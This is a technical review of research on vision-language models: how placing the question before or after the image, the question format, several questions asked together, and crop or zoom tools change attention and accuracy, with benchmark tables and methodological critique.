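In July 2026, *Ask Twice, Look Twice* compared the two orders in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Both prompts contained the same words and picture and began with a general instruction. The benchmarks were NaturalBench; POPE, whose questions are about whether an object is in the picture; and Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to similar pictures. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained when the question moved from before the image to after it.

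| Model | NaturalBench | POPE | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 27.0% on NaturalBench with the question first and 35.1% with it last. These figures are group accuracies. Each group pairs two questions with two pictures, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four pairs correctly. This magnifies small differences in the share of correct single answers, which rose only from 75.3% to 79.2%. Winoground scores are also group accuracies, while POPE counts single answers.

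LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to every question on POPE when the question came before the image, so it was right half the time. When the question came after the image, it was right 87.1% of the time.

Gemma-3-27B is the exception, with no significant difference on any of the three benchmarks. It is the largest of the five models and the only one whose image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so the experiment does not show which of these properties, if either, explains the result.

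The effect extends beyond yes/no and two-option questions. On 2,000 open-ended questions from VQAv2, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.1% with the question first and 83.4% with it last.

### What the early question changes inside the model

The researchers compared the image tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B with those from a run on the image alone. When the question came after the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, below 1 because the general instruction came before the image. When the question came first, the average was 0.86, and it fell to 0.62 for the most affected patches.

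The logit lens suggests that some of this shift is relevant to the question. When the researchers asked whether an adult was chasing a child, patches that had decoded to "boy" and "running" decoded to "ahead" and "chase". The model still answered incorrectly when the question came first and correctly when it came last.

To find the cause, the researchers measured attention from the position that produces the answer. Its average attention to the question peaked at 0.148 when the question came last, but at only 0.068 when the question came first and hundreds of image tokens lay in between. Attention to the image peaked at 0.094 with the question last and 0.237 with the question first. The researchers conclude that an early question improves what the image tokens encode, but that the model then makes too little use of the question to pick out the right fact, which this report calls a failure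 of access.

These attention figures come from 150 questions that the model answered correctly when the question came after the image and wrongly when it came before. Selecting questions this way is reasonable for studying how the failure happens, but it doesn't show how common the pattern is. It also nearly guaranteed a gap in the final probability of the correct answer, which was 0.85 with the question last and 0.14 with it first.

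Some independent support comes from a test that changed the resolution of 916 pictures, and so the number of image tokens between an early question and the answer. The gap between asking the question before the image and asking it after grew from about 5 points at 64 image tokens to 8 points at 324, then levelled off.

### Cutting the links to the answer

The researchers used attention knockout to find out which tokens the answer depends on, testing 250 yes/no pairs not selected by outcome. At all 36 layers, they blocked the last position from attending directly to the question, the image, or a random set of tokens as a control. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

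| Blocked tokens | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random | +0.4 | −0.8 |

This pattern is a double dissociation, meaning that each of two interventions does harm under one order but not the other. The researchers take this to mean that the answer depends on the question only when the question comes last, and on the image when the question comes first.

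The causal attention rule suggests another reading, because question tokens that come after the image can collect information from it and pass it on. Kaduri and colleagues found that they do. When the answer's tokens were blocked from attending to the image, the model could still name the main objects and some of their positions, but when the question tokens were blocked from attending to it, the model could no longer respond meaningfully. Blocking the image in the last column may therefore do no harm because the visual information has already moved into the question tokens. Blocking the question tokens may do harm because it removes that visual information as well as the words of the question.

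When the question comes first, its tokens cannot contain anything from the image, so the answer must get its visual information from the image tokens. Those tokens have attended to the question and may also carry some of its content. The same double dissociation could therefore appear in a model that made full use of the question in both orders.

The 250 pairs also show little of the effect the experiment is meant to explain. Before any knockout, accuracy was 57.6% with the question first and 58.8% with it last, a difference of three answers. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The knockout shows that the order changes the paths by which information reaches the answer, but not that this change causes the loss in accuracy.

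### Repeating the question and the image

A better test is to put the question on both sides of the image. The image tokens come after the same text as in a question-first prompt, so causal attention makes them exactly the same, and the researchers measured a cosine similarity of 1.000. Any gain over the question-first prompt must then come from access. These are the group accuracies on NaturalBench, in percent:

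| Model | Question, image | Image, question | Question, image, question | Image, question, image, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 | not possible |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 | 25.3 | 25.5 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the second copy of the question recovered nearly all of the loss. The same image tokens therefore already contained the facts that the model had failed to use. The content of the second copy mattered. A short cue in its place brought the score to only 29.2%, and up to 120 padding tokens left it at about 27%. Extra copies of the image, with the question still first, raised it to about 28%.

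This result supports the claim that access fails, but it does not show what was missing at the position where the model produces its answer. The second copy of the question may help because its words are closer to the answer, because its tokens can collect visual information that the early copy's tokens could not, or both.

Repeating the image as well gave the best score in three of the four models that accept two images. Under strict causal attention, a patch cannot attend to later patches, but every patch in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Compared with putting the question last, this prompt raised Winoground scores from 31.8% to 40.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 20.8% to 31.8% for Gemma-3-27B. Gemma's image tokens already attend in both directions, so access to later patches cannot explain its gain.

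Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.4% on NaturalBench when the prompt was ordered image, question, image, question, but 35.4% when the same material was ordered question, image, question, image. The researchers attribute this difference to training, in which the image usually comes first.

Repeating the question adds about 1% to the length of the prompt. Repeating the image nearly doubles the length and requires almost four times as much attention computation before the model begins its answer.

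### Whether the early question harms the image tokens

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* describes the early question's effect on the image tokens as benign, but the evidence from inside the model is too thin to support this. In a logit-lens reading, a patch can decode to "chase" and still have lost the detail that shows who is chasing whom. Much of the measured shift may also come from the presence of a question rather than its content. In the living-room photograph, the changes caused by the question about sport and the question about the cat were 92% to 96% the same, and they were not concentrated on the television or the cat, though this is only a single picture.

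Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found clearer evidence that the content of the preceding text matters. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B a question followed by a picture of colored shapes. A linear probe could detect from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. When the text before the image instead described the shapes, or named shapes that were not in the picture, the probe did no better than chance.

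They then tested whether the model uses this mark. They used pairs of prompts to compute the average difference between an object's hidden states when the question was about it and when it was not. Adding this difference to the hidden states of a blue cross could make the model count it among the green shapes. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such interventions changed about 60% of correct answers in counting tasks and nearly all in two other tasks. They also worked on photographs. Without interventions, the model answered 89% to 99% of the questions about shapes correctly, so an early question does not always prevent access. On simple pictures, the mark it leaves on the right object may be enough for a correct answer.

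Text before the image can also make the image tokens more or less accurate. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used the value vectors of image tokens in LLaVA-OneVision 7B to divide pictures into regions, without asking the model for an answer. On night-time pictures of highways, the score was 63.4 with no text. It rose to 68.2 when a sentence before the image correctly gave the time and place, and fell to 62.1 when the sentence wrongly described a city street by day. With an unrelated sentence about croissants, the score was 63.2. On three other sets of pictures, correct text raised the score by less than one point.

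These texts were statements, but a yes/no question often names something that is not in the picture, and could then have the same effect as the incorrect sentence. Nobody has tested this directly.

The repetition experiment comes closest to testing the whole claim. The prompts "image, question" and "question, image, question" both end with the question, but only the second has an early copy that changes the image tokens. If that change is harmless, adding the early copy should not lower scores. On NaturalBench, this holds for four of the models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 27.7% to 19.1%. Repeating the question after the image recovered only about half of what this model had lost when the question came only before the image, so poor access to the question cannot fully explain the loss.

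The rest could be because the early question makes this model's image tokens less useful, or because the unfamiliar format confuses the model. The score returned to 27.6% when the prompt began with a copy of the image that the question could not affect, but that prompt also begins in the familiar order, so both explanations remain possible. Placing a copy of the question before the image as well as after it raised scores on Winoground (from 31.8% to 37.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B), but this does not prove that the early copy improved the image tokens, because reading any question twice might help. A prompt with both copies of the question after the image would distinguish these two effects, but the researchers did not try one.

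"Benign" is thus a fair description for some models and benchmarks, but not for VLMs in general.

### A second study of the same effect

Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, independently found the same effect using multiple-choice questions from MMStar, RealWorldQA (photographs of everyday scenes) and AI2D (science diagrams). The figures are accuracies in percent, with the image-first result listed before the question-first result.

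| Model | MMStar | RealWorldQA | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 61.6 / 35.5 | 61.8 / 38.2 | 83.6 / 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1 / 45.3 | 67.8 / 60.0 | 84.5 / 69.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9 / 44.9 | 71.6 / 65.5 | 88.0 / 78.5 |

InternVL2-8B scored 29.2% on MMStar without the images, and only about six points higher with them when the question came first. An evaluator who tested only this order would conclude that the model can barely use images.

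The question-first prompt also moved the answer options in front of the image, so part of the loss may come from the position of the options. *Where the Image Sits* (2026), a study of a model called Jev, can separate the effect of moving the question from the effect of moving the options, because one of its four placements puts the image between them.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* attributes the loss from putting the question first to weak access to the question, while Gupta and Gandelsman trace it to a narrow band of layers. For questions that InternVL2-8B answered correctly only with the image first, they copied the last token's hidden state from the image-first run into the question-first run, one layer at a time. This rarely corrected the answer below layer 17, but the share of corrected answers rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and stayed high in later layers. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar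 pattern.

This shows the depth at which the successful run has gathered enough information at the last position to determine the answer, but not that the other run goes wrong there. In early layers, the last token's state contains little of the answer under either order, so copying it could not help, no matter where the other run went wrong. The jump could result from weak access, but also from image tokens that became less useful much earlier.

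Their attempted repair also casts doubt on whether the problem is confined to a few layers. For each question, they briefly trained the language model to bring its question-first answer closer to its image-first answer, then restored the original weights. On MMStar, this raised InternVL2-8B's question-first score from 35.5% to 61.5%. Training only layers 5 to 9 recovered 25.2 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 from training only layers 16 to 20. The method offers evaluators little, since putting the image first gives 61.6%.

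The gap between the two orders narrows when the model reasons before answering. On MMStar, the gap was 19.0 points for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.2 for the version that writes out its reasoning. On RealWorldQA, it shrank only from 6.1 to 5.0. Reasoning tokens come after both the question and the image, so they can restate the question and incorporate information from the image, much as a second copy of the question does.

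According to *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, developers' documentation mostly recommends putting the image first. But software that gives a model its task and then adds pictures puts the question first. Neither study tested a closed model. Evaluators can test one without access to its internals by sending the same question before the image, after it, and in both positions.

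## How question format and earlier questions change attention to the image

When the image comes first, later text cannot change the image tokens, but it can change how much the model attends to each one. "What is the chair made of?" and "Is the chair made of leather?" both require the model to find the chair and identify its material. If the model attends less to the chair when asked the second question, a benchmark's question format partly determines how well the model uses the image.

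### One question in three formats

Fan and colleagues compared formats while keeping the visual task the same. They took photographs from GQA, a benchmark whose annotators listed the objects in each picture with their positions and relations, and from V*, a set of about 300 high-resolution pictures with questions about small details. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrote each question in open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions. For GQA, it also received the list of objects so that it could avoid using things in the picture as wrong options. This produced 10,000 questions from GQA and 300 from V*, each in three formats.

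In a separate test, the researchers measured how often models that answered an open-ended question correctly got it wrong in another format. They took the open-ended questions each model answered correctly and asked them again as yes/no and multiple-choice questions. An item counted as inconsistent if the model got either version wrong. On GQA, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V were all inconsistent on more than 15% of items. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate reached 26% on GQA and 38% on SeedBench, a multiple-choice benchmark whose options the researchers removed to make the questions open-ended. Rates were highest on questions involving several objects, such as counting and spatial relations.

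### Less attention on the target

To see whether the format also changes attention, the researchers used attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention matrices together. A token also carries its own previous state forward, so the method first averages each layer's matrix *W* with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for a token keeping its own information:

A(*l*) = ½ W(*l*) + ½ I

It also corrects for the fact that more tokens can attend to early positions than to late ones. The researchers then summed the resulting shares of attention over the whole image and over the box annotators drew around the target.

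In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the target box on GQA received 19% of the attention in the open-ended version, about 12% in the yes/no version and 13% in the multiple-choice version. On V*, the box's share fell by roughly half. The remaining attention was more spread out, and more of it went to "sink" tokens, which attract a lot of attention but carry little information about the picture.

Attention was similar across the three formats in the early layers and diverged between about layers 12 and 22 of 28. Changing the question itself, such as from "How many dogs are there?" to "Is there a dog?", caused about three times as much variation as changing the instruction after it, such as "Answer with Yes or No".

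The target box also received less attention under yes/no and multiple-choice questions in Gemma 3, GLM-4.1V, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. In Gemma 3, however, the image as a whole could receive more attention under a yes/no question than under an open-ended one.

Lower attention to the image is not necessarily harmful. Checking whether a chair is leather may take less visual information than naming its material. A multiple-choice prompt also contains more text, and because attention weights add up to one, the options can reduce the image's share without depriving the model of information it needs. Fan and colleagues therefore changed the attention weights directly.

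### Restoring the attention

For each question, they divided the share of attention the image received in the open-ended version by its share in the yes/no version. Shares of 30% and 20%, for example, would give a multiplier of 1.5. They then reran the yes/no version with the weights on all image tokens multiplied by this number in every head and layer, and the other weights reduced to compensate. In a second intervention, they kept the total attention to the image constant but moved more of it into the target box. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

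| Attention restored | V*, yes/no | V*, multiple choice | GQA, both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the whole image | +2.7 | +1.6 | about +0.2 |
| To the target box | +2.0 | +2.9 | about +1.3 |

V* has only 300 questions, so a gain of 2.7 points is eight questions. On GQA, a gain of 1.3 points is about 130 questions out of 10,000, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Accuracy on V* also rose steadily as the researchers increased the multiplier. They conclude that misallocated attention is the main cause of the lost accuracy and of the inconsistency between formats.

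### How much of the inconsistency attention explains

The gains are too small to support that conclusion. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 open-ended questions correctly and is inconsistent on 15% of those 70, or 10 to 11 questions. On GQA, restoring attention to the target adds 1.3 correct answers per 100 questions in each of the other two formats. Even if these gains all came from different inconsistent questions, they would account for about a quarter of the inconsistencies.

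This estimate could be too low because Fan and colleagues report only net changes, which are the number of answers the intervention corrected minus the number it made wrong. *Encoded but Unused* (2026), which also strengthens attention to an annotated object, separately measures a "damage rate", the share of previously correct answers that the intervention makes wrong. Fan and colleagues also apply the same multiplier to every head and layer, and a more selective intervention might correct more errors.

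But the inconsistency rate is partly an artifact of how the researchers measured it. Suppose format has no effect on a model, which is right 92% of the time in every format and makes its errors independently. Its inconsistency rate would still be 15%, because it would get both other versions right for only 0.92 × 0.92 = 85% of the questions it answers correctly in the open-ended format. Turning off random sampling doesn't remove such errors, since trivial changes like a two-pixel shift can reverse an answer. The rate also leaves out questions that a model gets wrong in the open-ended format and right in another. To isolate the effect of format, the researchers would have to compare this rate with the inconsistency between several open-ended wordings of the same question.

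Some of the rewritten questions also had wrong answer keys. In samples of 100, human evaluators judged the key correct for 96.5% of the yes/no questions and 94.8% of the multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.1 made from open-ended ones. If the errors are independent, about 8.5% of items have at least one version with a wrong key, and a model that reads the picture correctly will often fail those items.

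Another problem with the intervention on the target box is that it uses the annotators' knowledge of where the answer is. Directing a model to the right part of an image could correct many kinds of error, including errors on open-ended questions, whether or not the question format caused them. Raising attention to the whole image doesn't reveal the location, but it barely helped on GQA.

Fan and colleagues also trained a correction that needs no annotations at test time. They inserted eight learned vectors between the question and the instruction and left the model's weights unchanged. Training rewarded correct answers and attention similar to that for the open-ended version of the question. Across five models and seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 scores rose, five fell and three stayed the same. V* scores rose in all five models, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. On SeedBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency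 fell by 15% on counting and 20% on interactions between objects, though training on correct answers in these formats could have contributed.

To separate the two parts of the training, the researchers removed the reward for attention. Training with both rewards had raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over four benchmarks from 62.45% to 64.03%, but without the attention reward it reached only 62.61%. This favors their explanation, but most of the gain depends on using eight vectors. With both rewards, the average was 62.39% for 4 vectors, 62.90% for 12 and 62.72% for 16.

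Other studies confirm that attention to the right region can affect the answer. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of attention heads that link a phrase in the prompt to an object in the picture. Masking these heads removed attention to that object and led to fluent but wrong answers. In *Look at Where You Think* (2026), switching off heads that locate the relevant region cut accuracy on forced-choice questions from 52.6% to 36.8%.

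These experiments removed attention that a model needs, a more drastic change than switching to another format. Natural differences in attention predict success only moderately well. *Look at Where You Think* reports that in Qwen3.5-4B, attention to the relevant region separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.66. With only 29 wrong answers, the uncertainty ranges from 0.54 to 0.77.

Attention to the target box may also be the wrong measure for some questions. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) compared the ten attention heads that contribute most to locating an object with the ten that contribute most to judging a spatial relation. The two groups shared only two heads each in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and three in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Questions about spatial relations are among those with the highest inconsistency, so measuring how well a model locates the target could miss much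 of what goes wrong on them.

A question's format can also affect answers without changing attention to the image. A model may favor "yes" or the option in a particular position. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) treats position cues in multiple-choice questions as one of the shortcuts that can produce correct answers without the image.

Fan and colleagues show that question format changes where several open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters direct their attention, and that raising attention to the target corrects some errors. They do not establish whether attention causes most of the errors, or how much of the measured inconsistency, if any, comes from the format.

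### Several questions about one image

Earlier questions in the same prompt can instead increase attention to the target. In *Read Together, Answer Apart* (November 2026), Guo, Huang and colleagues tested 22 open models with 1 to 35 billion parameters on 1,597 questions about 100 detailed photographs. They asked each question alone, then put up to 16 questions about a photograph into one prompt. The image came first, then an instruction, the numbered questions and the answers. In a 16-question prompt, causal attention lets the model use questions 1 to 8 when it processes question 9, and all 16 when it answers question 9.

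The researchers tracked each answer separately. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers to single questions that became correct in the joint prompt, and the damage rate is the share of correct answers that became wrong. Repair rates ranged from 15.4% to 29.8%, and damage rates from 4.7% to 30.8%. The last column gives the change in overall accuracy in percentage points for four of the models.

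| Model | Accuracy when asked alone | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 62.5% | 16.8% | 29.2% | −12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.0% | 18.6% | 13.0% | −4.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% | +1.1 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 53.4% | 29.8% | 14.3% | +6.3 |

Without the joint prompt, InternVL3-8B got 62.5% of answers right and 37.5% wrong. The joint prompt corrected 16.8% of the wrong answers, adding 6.3 points, but spoiled 29.2% of the right ones, removing 18.3 points. Because gains and losses offset each other, a small net change can hide many changed answers. Ministral-3-3B gained only 0.2 points overall, although the joint prompt spoiled almost a quarter of its correct answers.

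Repair rates need the same caution as inconsistency rates, because if researchers start from wrong answers only, any disturbance that changes answers will make some of them right. Guo and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the earlier questions with arithmetic and word tasks of the same length. These irrelevant tasks repaired 15.7% of errors, and questions written for a different picture repaired 13.7%, compared with 22.3% for questions about the same picture.

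The part of the repair that depends on the picture is therefore closer to 7 points than to 22. It appeared in every model, and the difference between relevant and text-only questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.1 points. It also grew with the number of earlier questions. Between the early and late positions in the prompt, the repair rate rose from 20.3% to 23.9% after questions about the same picture but fell from 17.3% to 14.5% after text-only questions. The increase occurred even when no earlier question was about the same region, so the model was not just reusing an earlier answer.

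### Tracing the help to earlier questions

Earlier questions could help through their wording alone, since a question like "What is the man on the boat holding?" reveals that there is a man on a boat. To test this, Guo and colleagues blocked the earlier questions from attending to the image in the 14 models whose attention rules they could change. The later question could still attend to both the image and the words of the earlier questions.

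Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 0.07 to 4.05 points, and by 1.77 points overall. The block removed 24.6% of the repairs. In the comparison with text-only questions, about 30% of the repairs (6.6 of 22.3 points) depended on the questions being about the same picture. The prompts and the sets of models differed, but both results suggest that a quarter to a third of the repairs depend on the model reading the image while it processes the earlier questions. The rest must have other causes, such as information in the wording of the earlier questions or the general disturbance of a longer prompt.

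The researchers then applied the block to a few neighboring layers at a time. In most models, it had the largest effect about a third to two thirds of the way through the language model. Blocking only the most sensitive group of layers removed 13.8% to 33.8% of the repairs in a sample, but spoiled at most 6.3% of the answers that had been right under both conditions. This can't be only because repaired answers are easier to overturn, since the same block in the last third of the layers removed at most 5% of them.

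A few layers after this most sensitive group, the block had its largest effect on the later question's attention to its own target. Information from the image probably passes first into the tokens of the earlier questions and then into those of the later question, which helps the model find the right region.

The researchers measured attention to the target by dividing the attention on the target box by the average for same-sized boxes elsewhere in the picture. In all 14 models, this ratio was higher in the joint prompt than when the model received the question alone, by a factor of 1.01 to 1.55. Most of the models were still less accurate in the joint prompt, so more attention to the target is not enough for a correct answer. Gemma-4-E4B's ratio, for example, rose by about half, while its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 53.1%.

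One reason is that other questions can interfere while the model is writing its answer. Causal attention prevents later questions from changing how the model encodes the first question in the list, but the answer to that question can still attend to all of them. Across the 14 models, the joint prompt made 127 correct answers to first questions wrong. Hiding the other questions while the model answered reduced this number to 61. It also reduced the number of wrong answers that the joint prompt corrected, from 53 to 24, so the interference sometimes corrected an answer by chance.

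Guo and colleagues turned this into a method that lets the model read all the questions together but hides the others while it answers each one. Average accuracy rose from 60.2% with the ordinary joint prompt to 62.0%, still slightly below the 62.8% for questions asked alone. Accuracy rose 2.3 points on screenshots of web pages, fell 0.3 on financial tables and did not change on GQA. Evaluators who can run each question separately therefore have little reason to combine questions by default. If they combine them to save computation, the scores are not directly comparable with those from single questions, because the formulation is different.

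The experiments cover only open models with reasoning turned off, so they don't show whether earlier questions help the leading models of late 2026, which can write out their own questions and observations before answering.

### Asking for texture or shape

A prompt can also tell a model which property of an object to use. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested this with 1,200 pictures in which the shape and the surface texture belong to different objects, for example an elephant's outline filled with the texture of bottles. The model had to choose among 16 objects. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape or the texture:

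shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People have a shape bias of 96% on these pictures, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, an older image classifier without a language model. Most of the VLMs scored between 53% and 74% when asked only "Which option best describes the image?"

The researchers then asked the models to "Identify the primary shape in the image" or "Identify the primary texture in the image". They also had a language model search for prompts that would push the answers further in either direction. InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open model with a 13-billion-parameter language model, had a shape bias of 68% with the neutral question. Prompts could lower it to 49% but raise it only to 72%. The share of answers that named one of the two objects changed little, so the prompts mostly shifted answers between shape and texture without adding errors.

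The search optimized prompts on the same pictures used for the final scores, so the extreme scores may partly reflect selection. The researchers present them to show that such prompts exist. The prompts produced only a limited shift toward shape, but changing the pictures produced a larger one. Adding noise, which destroys texture, raised InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias to 91.7%, while cutting the pictures into small squares and shuffling them lowered it to 6.1%.

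Unlike matched question formats, these prompts ask for different things. A model that names the elephant when asked for the shape and the bottle when asked for the texture has followed both instructions correctly. How often models fail to do this is more informative. Even with the most effective prompt for texture, about half of InternVL-Chat 1.1's answers that named either object still named the shape. People also find this hard, and still chose the shape about 70% of the time when told to ignore it.

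*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples from this kind of test in which the added texture contains recognizable outlines of the second object, so a "texture" answer may depend partly on shape. The models tested with the texture and shape prompts are also old. All five date from 2024 or earlier, and they include three open models and two closed ones, Qwen-VL-Max and Gemini Pro Vision.

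### Encoding, access and report

Wording can affect a model's answer without affecting what it sees. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) asked pairs of opposite questions about visual illusions, such as whether two lines are the same and whether they are different. One answer should be "yes" and the other "no", but Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both in 46.8% of pairs. The same visual fact answers both questions, so a habit of answering "yes" or "no" explains the matching answers better than a difference in what the model saw.

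The Claude models in that study gave opposite answers in 86% to 89% of pairs, and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 88%. But in 27% to 30% of all pairs, both answers were wrong. A model can therefore be consistent across wordings because it makes the same visual error each time, and reversing the question does not reveal that error.

The interference between questions asked together also most resembles an effect on what the model reports. Adding questions after the first one doesn't change the image tokens or the first question's tokens, and the harm to the first answer appears only when the model produces it.

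Earlier questions make information already in the image tokens easier for the model to use when it answers a later question. The prompts for texture and shape probably also affect how easily the model can use information, since they change which property determines the answer even though the vision encoder never receives them. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the two most probable options were the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of pictures. If the model had fully worked out both answers and then picked one, the other should have come second more often. Gavrikov and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model discards one of the two properties.

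Wording can also change how much models rely on the image relative to other text in the prompt. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, gave models one arithmetic problem as a picture and a different one as text, then made one of them harder to read. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's preference moved away from degraded text more than from a degraded image, but this difference nearly disappeared when the prompt described the two sources neutrally. Wording changed the size of the difference in four of the five open models tested, though not always in the same direction. This comparison did not include the study's two closed models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

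Question format probably affects both the model's access to the image and its report of what the image shows. The attention interventions suggest that some of the errors come from problems with access, while a preference for "yes" or for a certain option affects the report. The method of *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) could help separate these effects. It blocks attention to the image either while the model processes the question or while it writes the answer. Applying each block to matched formats would show at which of these stages the model depends on the image for each format.

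When a model uses causal attention and the image comes before the text, a better format or a helpful earlier question can only help the model recover details that the image tokens already contain. If a dog's fifth leg was too small to be captured in those tokens, the model needs a different version of the picture to detect it.

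## Letting the model look again through crops, changed resolution and image tools

Cropping or resizing a picture gives the vision encoder different pixels, so the new image tokens can contain details that the first set lacked. The user can crop or resize the picture, or the model can call a tool to do it.

### How a model zooms in

In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a 45-megapixel street photograph in which a woman holds up a smartphone. The Qwen3.5 models turn each 32-by-32-pixel square into one image token, so the whole photograph would take about 44,000 tokens. Models therefore cap input size and shrink larger pictures to fit. The phone fits in a square 110 pixels wide. With a one-megapixel cap, that square shrinks to about 16 pixels wide, a quarter of the area one token represents.

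With a zoom tool, the model first receives the shrunken photograph and the question, then either answers or writes the coordinates of a box. A program cuts this region out of the full-size photograph, enlarges it up to four times per side within the same cap, and adds it to the conversation with another copy of the question. The encoder processes the crop as a new picture. The model can zoom up to six times before it answers. If the box is a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the photograph, the phone in the crop is about 164 pixels wide and covers about 26 tokens.

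The zoom loop changes the structure of the prompt as well as the pixels. The crop comes after the question, so the question can influence the crop's image tokens, and a second copy of the question follows the crop. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, repeating the question and the image raised several models' scores without adding any detail, so part of a gain from zooming could come from the repetition.

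In April 2025, OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which crop, zoom and rotate pictures as part of their reasoning. Neither is still available in ChatGPT. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, describes how Gemini 3 Flash does this by writing and running Python code. It zooms in on small details without being told to, but has to be told to rotate a picture. Developers who use the model through Google's API have to turn on code execution, which Google says improves results on most vision benchmarks by 5–10%. An evaluator who leaves it off tests only what the model can do with a single look at the picture. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page labels the model's 73.4% score on a chart-reading test "no tools". It is less clear what the other leading models of late 2026 do by default.

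### Scores with and without a zoom tool

V* and HR-Bench are two common tests of fine detail. V* pictures average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, according to *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026). HR-Bench 8K has 200 pictures about 7,680 pixels wide. Each question appears four times with the answer labels rotated, which makes 800 items, according to *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026).

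A model can answer many such questions from common sense, since a person who holds up a small device is usually holding a phone. Lin and colleagues therefore built ViRA-Bench from 762 sets of three pictures that differ only in one small object. For example, the woman in the street photograph holds a calculator in one version and a TV remote in another. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all three versions. If it ignores the object, its chances of giving the three different correct answers add up to at most one, so its chance of getting all three right is at most 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 3.7%.

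The table shows percentage scores for five open models, first without the zoom tool and then with it. Each model received pictures at its maximum input size of 16.8 megapixels.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 8K | ViRA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.2 / 90.6 | 79.2 / 77.1 | 12.2 / 34.6 |
| Vision-OPD-9B | 94.2 / 92.7 | 80.9 / 80.9 | 20.5 / 20.1 |
| ZwZ2-9B | 90.1 / 94.8 | 84.8 / 87.9 | 24.1 / 44.2 |
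| Qwen3.8-27B | 83.8 / 92.1 | 76.8 / 81.4 | 22.3 / 48.6 |
| ZwZ2-27B | 93.7 / 88.5 | 87.8 / 82.5 | 28.3 / 44.5 |

The tool added 16 to 26 points on ViRA-Bench for every model except Vision-OPD-9B, but had mixed effects on the other two tests. The benefit depends on how much is missing from the model's first view of the image. When images were capped at one megapixel, the tool raised all five scores on HR-Bench 8K by 5.8 to 14.5 points.

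Some models without tools now score nearly as well on V* as models with them. Vision-OPD and ZwZ2, which were trained to read fine detail in a single look, score 90% to 94%, while OpenAI reported 95.7% in 2025 for its models with image tools. V* is therefore now too easy to show much need for a second look. On ViRA-Bench, where the relevant object typically covers 0.0075% of the picture, the same models solve at most 28.3% of the sets without zooming.

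HR-Bench also shows the effect of cropping pictures before the model sees them. Its 4K version contains the same questions as its 8K version, but its designers cropped the pictures around the relevant objects. Without the tool, all five models scored 2 to 4 points higher on the 4K version.

The cropping method also matters. *SEE* (2026) adds crops to Qwen3.5 models without retraining them. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on HR-Bench 8K by 6.2 points, while the tool in the table lowered it by 2.1. The researchers chose the crop settings using 60 items from each benchmark, but the gain was 6.8 points without those items, so it did not come from tuning on test items.

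Earlier open models also gained unevenly from image tools. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, compared six of them with and without the tools, keeping the weights the same. On V*, the tools added between 0 and 6.9 points. Across five benchmarks, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 21.3.

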